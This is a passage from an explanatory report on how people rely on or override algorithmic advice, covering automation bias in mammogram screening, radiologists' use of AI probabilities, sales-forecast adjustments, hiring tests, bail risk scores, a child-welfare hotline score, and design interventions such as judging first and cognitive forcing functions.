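Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with an AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also paused on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers take this as a sign that the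 readers searched less thoroughly when the AI failed to mark the right area.

However, the rate of pauses in readers' eye movements fell by only 6%, which seems too little to explain why detection nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and then dismissed what they saw because the AI had found no cancer. In ordinary screening that would often be sensible, because nearly all women whom a good AI classes as negative are healthy. But in this test, 14 of the 20 women the AI classed as negative had cancer.

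Another problem is that everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so the second readings might have differed even without it. With the AI, readers also correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%), which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. If readers had become more reluctant to call any mammogram suspicious, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

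An AI that directs people's attention can also help them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and were better at telling which ones showed cancer when they had AI support. RSNA reports no evidence that they took longer. Nobody can examine every part of every image with equal care, so it is reasonable to concentrate on the places a good AI has marked, but doing so makes people less likely to find what the AI missed.

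Alberdi et al. (2009) therefore object to calling such errors "over-reliance". They think the term misrepresents the causes and leads organisations to favour training or new procedures, which deal with only some of those causes.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays and estimated how likely each patient was to have various conditions. Depending on the case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

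The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The history gave the radiologists useful information that the AI didn't have, which is when the power to override should help.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, since their stated probabilities moved toward them. They did better with the AI's help when its predictions were highly confident and worse when they were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident. Someone who used information perfectly would never do worse on average for having more of it, because they could disregard whatever was useless. The radiologists must therefore have been doing a poor job of combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

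Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own. The second is signal dependence neglect, treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come partly from the same X-ray.

We can write a simplified version of their model in terms of odds, where odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%:

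$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds from own reading} \times (\text{strength of the AI's evidence})^{w}$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. The weight w is 1 for someone who takes the evidence at full value and less than 1 for someone with automation neglect. The formula is correct only if strength includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Signal dependence neglect means using the full strength of the AI's evidence even when some of it overlaps with what the radiologist already knows.

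Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's prediction, taken alone, has a strength of 3. The radiologist makes both mistakes, treating the prediction as entirely new evidence but giving it only half weight (w = 0.5). The final odds are 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 84%.

| What the AI's prediction reflects | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability |
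|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 75% | 84% |
| A separate sign that the radiologist missed | 90% | 84% |

If the AI had reacted only to the same shadow, it would have added no information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 75%. If it had detected a separate sign, the radiologist should have moved to 90%. So the radiologist moves too far in the first case and not far enough in the second. A hospital that orders further tests above 80% would order them unnecessarily in the first case.

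This also explains how AI advice can do harm even when people underweight it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone can't make AI assistance harmful, since someone who moves too little toward the AI's advice still moves in the right direction. Harm becomes possible when people count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their theoretical model, one of the two main influences on whether the AI helps is how much its information adds to what the person already has.

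The radiologists may not be entirely to blame for this. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. A radiologist who doesn't know which features of an image influenced a prediction can't easily tell how much new information the prediction adds.

In a later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. If that is right, assuring people that the AI is accurate will not fully solve the problem.

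### A fixed fraction of the way

People may also pay too little attention to whether they know something the algorithm doesn't. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe naïve advice weighting, the habit of averaging one's own prediction with the algorithm's and giving the algorithm the same weight every time, however valuable one's private information is in that case. In their online test, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. They leaned toward constant weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

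Suppose a café manager forecasts weekly sales of a cake. An algorithm trained on past sales predicts 100 every week. Two weeks out of ten have a street festival, which the manager knows about but the algorithm's data doesn't include. In the other eight weeks, the manager has only a hunch, which is usually too optimistic. The manager always forecasts halfway between the algorithm's prediction and their own estimate.

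| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own prediction | 150 | 120 |
| Manager's final forecast | 125 | 110 |
| Actual sales | 160 | 95 |
| Error of the final forecast | 35 | 15 |
| Smallest error available by choosing one prediction | 10 | 5 |

The manager relies on the algorithm too much in festival weeks and too little in ordinary weeks. Their average error over the ten weeks is 19 cakes. It would have been 16 if they had always used the algorithm's prediction, and 22 if they had always used their own. If they had used their own prediction in festival weeks and the algorithm's in the rest, it would have been 6.

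Changing the fixed weight would hardly help. Giving the algorithm more weight improves the forecasts in ordinary weeks but worsens them in festival weeks. The best fixed-weight strategy is to always copy the algorithm, which gives an average error of 16. Most of the manager's avoidable error is therefore discrimination loss, in this case on a task where the manager can average two numbers instead of choosing between two answers.

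Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If two forecasters are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel out. Someone who can't tell whether the algorithm already includes a fact has some reason to compromise. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that showing people which facts the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, so part of what looked like a bad habit was ignorance about the algorithm. But the café manager is making a mistake by going halfway when they know the algorithm has no information about the festival.

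A group's average movement toward advice can't show whether each person gives the advice a constant weight. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension investment experiment, randomly assigned people one of two AI recommendations. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations. Nearly a fifth of investors didn't change their portfolios at all, and those who did typically moved only part of the way to the recommendation. Advice experiments that report only an average, such as "34% of the way", may also combine people who ignore the advice with people who largely follow it. To detect constant weighting, researchers need to observe the same person both when private information is valuable and when it isn't, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did.

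### Is it worth checking?

Accepting a recommendation without checking it can be sensible if the AI is rarely wrong, because checking takes time and effort. So far, this report has counted doing so as an error when the recommendation was wrong.

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, q the probability that a check would catch the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. If checks never lead people to reject good recommendations, checking is worthwhile when

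$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose an AI assigns invoices to budget categories and gets one in 200 wrong. A clerk would need three minutes to check each invoice and would catch 80% of the errors. Correcting an error later takes an hour. Checking 200 invoices would therefore take ten hours and save an average of 48 minutes of later corrections. The clerk is right to approve them unread, even though an observer who looked only at the miscategorized invoices would see automation bias every time.

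This argument isn't an excuse for everyone in the earlier experiments. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, and a glance at the right gauge would have been enough to check it. Perhaps even a glance took too much attention while they were following the target, and they had little to lose by being wrong. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation are harder to excuse, since they thought afterwards that they should have looked for other signs.

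Checking can still be worthwhile when errors are rare but serious. With the same figures, checking every invoice saves time overall if an error would waste more than 12.5 hours of work. But the clerk may not learn this from experience. At one error in 200 invoices, a clerk who handles 100 has a 61% chance of seeing no errors. Each day without an error makes checking seem more pointless, however large the loss it might prevent.

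The person who checks a recommendation may also not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe puts the prevalence of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4%, or 40 cancers in 10,000 women. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would read 2,500 mammograms, on average, for each cancer it missed. A careful second look is therefore nearly always wasted effort for the radiologist, though it may be vital for the woman whose cancer the AI missed. Wolfe also points out that prevalence affects how people search, and that they miss more cases when the disease is rare. So q probably falls along with p, meaning that people get worse at catching errors as errors become less common.

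A better AI doesn't always lead to better final decisions, because people may check its work less. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of cases, and a diligent reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving errors in 1% of cases. The company then installs an AI that is wrong in only 1% of cases, and the reviewer stops checking. The final error rate is still 1%, though the company saves the reviewer's time, which may be worth a lot.

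A better AI could even make decisions worse, if people reduce their effort by more than the improvement justifies. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. That much carelessness would be a failure, because checking less is justified only when the effort saved outweighs the extra errors. But Collins questions this interpretation and asks whether it might be better for the human to be "asleep at the wheel".

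When errors are rare, most overrides can be mistakes even if the reviewer is far more likely to override a bad recommendation than a good one. Suppose one in 200 recommendations is wrong. In 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 80% of the five errors corrects four. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 995 good recommendations, that adds about 20 new errors, so about five out of six overrides are mistakes. Even if the reviewer's time cost nothing, the review would be worthwhile only if the errors it removed were, on average, about five times as harmful as those it introduced.

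## What happens when professionals override algorithms at work?

In most of the forecasting experiments, students or online workers had the same information as the algorithm and could earn a few dollars for accuracy. Professionals often have information the algorithm lacks. A sales planner has heard about next month's promotion, and a hotline worker has listened to the caller. Professionals have also made the same kind of decision many times, so they may have learned where the algorithm tends to go wrong.

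Professionals also have a stake in the result, which can change how they use advice. Kentucky gave bail judges algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the algorithm's risk prediction stayed the same. Albright attributes this to recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation is partly protected from blame, even if the advice was bad.

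Some overrides serve goals the algorithm doesn't account for. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) points out that store managers may reject a system's advice on what to order if their incentives differ from its aim of minimising costs. In a later field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers suspect behavioural biases, but a manager might also have a good reason to wait, such as having nobody free to unpack a delivery.

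### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. The problem makes overrides hard to evaluate because the missing outcomes are often the ones needed to tell whether the professional or the algorithm was right.

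Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but only 70 defendants would be released by both. The judge releases ten people the algorithm would have detained, and detains ten it would have released. Eight of the 70 miss a court date or get arrested again, as do four of the ten the judge released against the algorithm's advice. The judge's misconduct rate is therefore 12 out of 80, or 15%.

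The algorithm's rate depends on how the ten people it would have released but the judge locked up would have behaved. If none of them would have caused trouble, its rate would have been 8 out of 80, or 10%. If all of them would have, it would have been 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. The court's records fit both possibilities, so we can't tell from them whether the judge's overrides helped.

Employers have the same problem because they don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. Companies can usually check a sales forecast against actual sales, even if they didn't use that forecast. The exception is when a low forecast left the shelves empty, because sales then understate what customers would have bought.

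### Adjusting sales forecasts

Many companies forecast demand by computer and let their staff adjust the results. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

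According to an earlier version of the analysis, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly and adjusted about one in ten. Staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production usually agreed the changes in a meeting, using information such as promotion plans and weather forecasts.

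The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales. The averages leave out the most extreme errors.

| Adjustments | Median error, before and after | Average error, before and after | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 51% |
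| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 21% |

Downward adjustments helped at both kinds of company. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled its errors, and its staff picked the right direction about as often as they would have by chance.

The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the average, so they helped in the typical case but sometimes went badly wrong. Percentage errors exaggerate this somewhat, because a forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, and a few large overestimates can dominate the average.

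An adjustment in the right direction still makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 and the company sells 110. Raising the forecast to 115 halves the error, but raising it to 130 doubles it. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, and about another third went too far in the right direction. The forecasters said they were aiming for accuracy, so Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism.

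Large adjustments were more likely than small ones to go in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. The researchers assume that planners make big changes only when they have solid information. This is plausible, since a planner who knows about a promotion has reason to expect a jump in sales, while one with a vague feeling might add 3%. But the data don't include the planners' reasons for their changes.

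The planners succeeded partly because the system they were correcting was weak. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have produced a lower average error than either the computer's forecast or the adjusted one. Downward adjustments cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but using the previous week's sales would have cut it to 24.5%. The software in these companies mostly projected past sales forward. A newer system that already accounts for promotions and weather would leave planners less to add, so the study is better evidence about which adjustments help than about how much they would help today.

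### Car parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's recommendations. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

This makes sense if the tool learns from past sales. A new part has a short sales history, and a merchant who talks to suppliers may know more about its prospects than the tool can learn from that history. The merchant probably has little to add for an old part with years of sales data.

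The overall loss therefore depends on the mix of products. A retailer with more new products might lose less from overrides, or even gain. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) cautions that results from car parts may not apply to other sectors, but argues that companies should still find ways to use what their merchants know. This retailer, for example, might let merchants choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among stores.

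### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

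The median worker at these companies stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The test seems to have helped, since workers hired after a site introduced it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

The researchers studied overrides using data on 445 managers, who made 91,000 hires after testing began. They counted one exception for each higher-rated applicant a manager passed over for a lower-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with that group of applicants. Suppose three greens and two lower-rated yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the manager passed over two greens for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, because the manager would have passed over three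 greens for each yellow. The manager's exception rate is therefore two out of six, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with hires who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. They considered whether managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, but found no sign of this in the companies that recorded output per hour.

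The study's main weakness is that it has no data on job offers. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, and hired a yellow one only after they all declined, would seem to have overruled the test. If green applicants declined because the workplace was unpleasant, the people hired there would also leave sooner, and the exceptions would look harmful when they weren't. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same site, but applicants may still have differed from one manager to the next.

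The comparison is between managers who made many exceptions and managers who made few. Those few exceptions may have been well chosen, so the result also doesn't show that companies should ban exceptions.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with scores for the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and a recommendation based on those scores. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released.

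A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people, not because they disagree about which defendants are riskiest. To measure only the disagreement about risk, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

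To answer this, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar mixes of defendants. The researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score.

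In one study of decisions about releasing defendants, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an estimated 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The claim about random release is the least certain of these. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 for every 100 defendants who came to court. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 if the court had released everyone. The extra 1.5 would come from the 17 in every 100 whom judges detained, so only about 9% of them would have committed misconduct. If so, judges detained people who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. But the estimate of 14.7 has a standard error of one point,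 so the true share among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. It also held within groups defined by the defendant's race, age, education or seriousness of charge. In a more cautious analysis that extrapolated less, at least 87% of judges still did worse. But these judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the result may not apply to judges who question the defendant.

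Researchers ran a randomised trial of a different risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge chose between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the score and its recommendation.

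Randomisation lets researchers compare the two halves without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge grants signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 commit misconduct. With the score, the judge grants 740, of whom 140 commit misconduct. In each half, 600 people receive a signature bond and commit no misconduct. Because both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, the number who had to post bail unnecessarily must also be about the same, even though nobody knows what that number is. The score has therefore prevented ten mistaken releases without increasing unnecessary bail.

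In the actual trial, the score made no detectable difference to the judge's accuracy, and it changed few decisions.

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, though the score recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the score recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The court never let the score decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done so. Where the score recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, they considered the best and worst possible outcomes. They could still conclude that following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's, was also harsher than the judge when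 the researchers gave it the same facts.

These results and the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the recommendations as issued, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A rule that strict will impose a lot of unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants well. The judge may have improved on the recommendations mainly by being more lenient, and the county could have achieved some of that improvement by changing the cutoff.

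The Wisconsin conclusion also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed appearance. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The analysis covers one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and the paper presents it as an illustration of its method rather than the trial's final result.

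### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what professionals do when an algorithm is wrong. Workers at the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call if the score for the risk that a child would later be removed from home was 18 or higher.

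For some time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by wrongly recording a zero, so some families received the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

After the tool arrived, the workers' choices matched its score more closely, though they investigated about 45% of calls, as they had before. Among the cases that the correct score would have flagged for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

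The workers did not follow the score blindly either. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

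Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the system flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they were more likely to reject a mistaken flag but still followed most of them. Some of those calls may have deserved investigation anyway, because the score doesn't reflect what the caller said. In a follow-up with more robust statistical methods, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in cases that required a supervisor's approval, but also that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

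The workers may not have noticed the errors. They could look up the family's records themselves, and many had learned to do the job before the score existed. A worker who read about three earlier investigations would have worried about the family whatever the score was, without realising that the software had counted the investigations as zero. Whether or not the workers noticed, the children were better protected than if the county had followed the score automatically. But workers who only form their own opinion won't necessarily catch an error that also appears in the records they read.

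The study can't show how many overrides were correct. The researchers treat the recalculated score as the standard, although it is only a prediction, and they know what an investigation would have found only where one took place. The fault also affected only families with records to miscount, who may have differed from other families in ways obvious to the workers.

### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones?

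Overrides helped most where the professional had definite information that the algorithm lacked or had got wrong. This was true of the hotline workers, and probably of the merchants with new products and the planners who made large changes. Fogliato and colleagues cite similar evidence from other businesses. Store managers accounted for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system left out, and salespeople could improve on a pricing model when a quote had unusual or complex features.

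Private information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups, and trained a new algorithm to imitate each group using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the real high-skill judges did better than their imitation and the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Both groups had access to extra information in the reports, which seems to have helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

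The low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to the aggravating factors listed in the report, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

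Low-skill judges also reacted to vivid events that had almost no bearing on the defendant before them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants over their next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no such change.

In the laboratory, when people predicted test scores with no private information, limiting the size of their adjustments protected the forecasts. In the supply-chain companies, however, large adjustments were more useful on average than small ones. A limit of a few per cent would have blocked many of the planners' best corrections while permitting the small changes that often did harm. But large upward adjustments also caused some of the worst errors, so a company can't assume that a planner who makes a large change has a good reason for it.

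It is less clear how much feedback helps. The sales planners learned the true figure within weeks, yet a recent mistake did not seem to make those at the manufacturers more careful. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of their next adjustments were also in the wrong direction, about the same as their overall rate of 32%. Demand varies a lot from month to month, so a planner can easily blame a miss on bad luck.

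Judges receive worse feedback than planners. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but never learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. This could push judges towards detention without making them better at recognising who is dangerous. It might also explain why Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's skill and years of experience. The only background characteristic that predicted skill was having worked in law enforcement, and former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. None of these studies varied feedback at random, so they can't show what better feedback would have achieved.

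Differences in skill between judges seem real and lasting. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one percentage point worse than another, relative to the algorithm, in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second. If the differences had been due to luck, results in the first half would not have predicted results in the second. But lasting differences don't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm. The estimate that 10% did so has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be anything from almost none to about a fifth.

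Employers can't always identify the people who override an algorithm badly by looking at who overrides it most often. This would have worked to some extent at the companies in the hiring study, where managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. But in the bail court, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants.

Measuring each person's results directly is also hard. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, but the researchers considered their estimates too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge performed. An employer with fewer decisions per person, or with outcomes that take years to appear, would find it even harder to limit override power to the people who use it well.

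## Which ways of arranging the override improve reliance?

An employer who can't tell which staff override well can still change how everyone uses the override, for instance by having them judge each case before they see the advice. Such measures have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven of their 22 experiments in which the measures tested improved appropriate reliance, five in which they reduced it and six in which they had no explicit effect.

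An intervention can change how often people follow the AI or help them see when to follow it. Helping them see when is more useful if most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, as Guo and colleagues found.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking them for their own judgement first should prevent this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that public authorities usually show officials the software's assessment first instead, then have them confirm or modify it.

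In one experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The witness statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group gave their own rating, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment before giving their own rating.

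A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, of which the AI got three wrong. The witness statements were clearer, so anyone who read them could easily reach the right verdict.

| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own rating correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 1: correct after confirming or modifying | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 2: correct in all three cases after confirming or modifying | 31.3% | 29.5% |
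| Experiment 2: adopted the AI's answer at least once | 21.1% | 24.2% |

People's own ratings were much more accurate when they gave them before seeing the AI's wrong advice. But once they saw the advice, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and their remaining advantage over the group that saw it before rating could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). In the second experiment, almost no advantage remained.

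In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 gave the right one. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. They seem to have compromised between those two answers, although all the evidence was on one side.

When the AI was right, seeing its assessments first improved people's own ratings in the first experiment. Of those who had seen the assessments, 63.2% rated both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The order therefore changed how strongly the advice influenced people's own ratings, but there was little sign that it helped them tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, there was no detectable difference when the AI was right.

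These participants were laypeople who didn't know that the AI was wrong a third of the time, so trained officials might be better at resisting its errors. Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing a risk score. But in the re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who judged first were no better at choosing when to follow the AI.

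Agudo and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the person decides first, the AI checks the decision and flags possible mistakes, and a third party settles any disagreement. They did not test it.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are devices that make people think at the moment of decision, such as checklists and enforced pauses. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI helped them but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

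Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The researchers found no significant differences between these three kinds of forcing, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
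| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not detectably improve accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong in a quarter of them, and the figures imply that when it was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%. Participants apparently also rejected some good advice.

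That fall is smaller than the 16-point drop in following wrong advice, so forcing may have improved discrimination somewhat. But whether it pays depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let p be that share. If forcing adds 19 points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs 5 when it is right, it helps overall when

$$19p > 5(1-p)$$

Adding friction raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, friction with the same effects would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, and the 5-point drop in accuracy when the AI is right might be due to chance. Still, it suggests adding friction only in cases where the AI is likely to be wrong.

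On average, participants rated the more effective designs only slightly worse, though Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people liked them less. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. More strikingly, the individuals who trusted and liked the system most did worst when it was wrong. A company that chose between designs by surveying its users could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

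The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient, by 21 points for those who enjoy effort and 17 for the rest.

A newer study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), used the plans that chatbots write before carrying out a request. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

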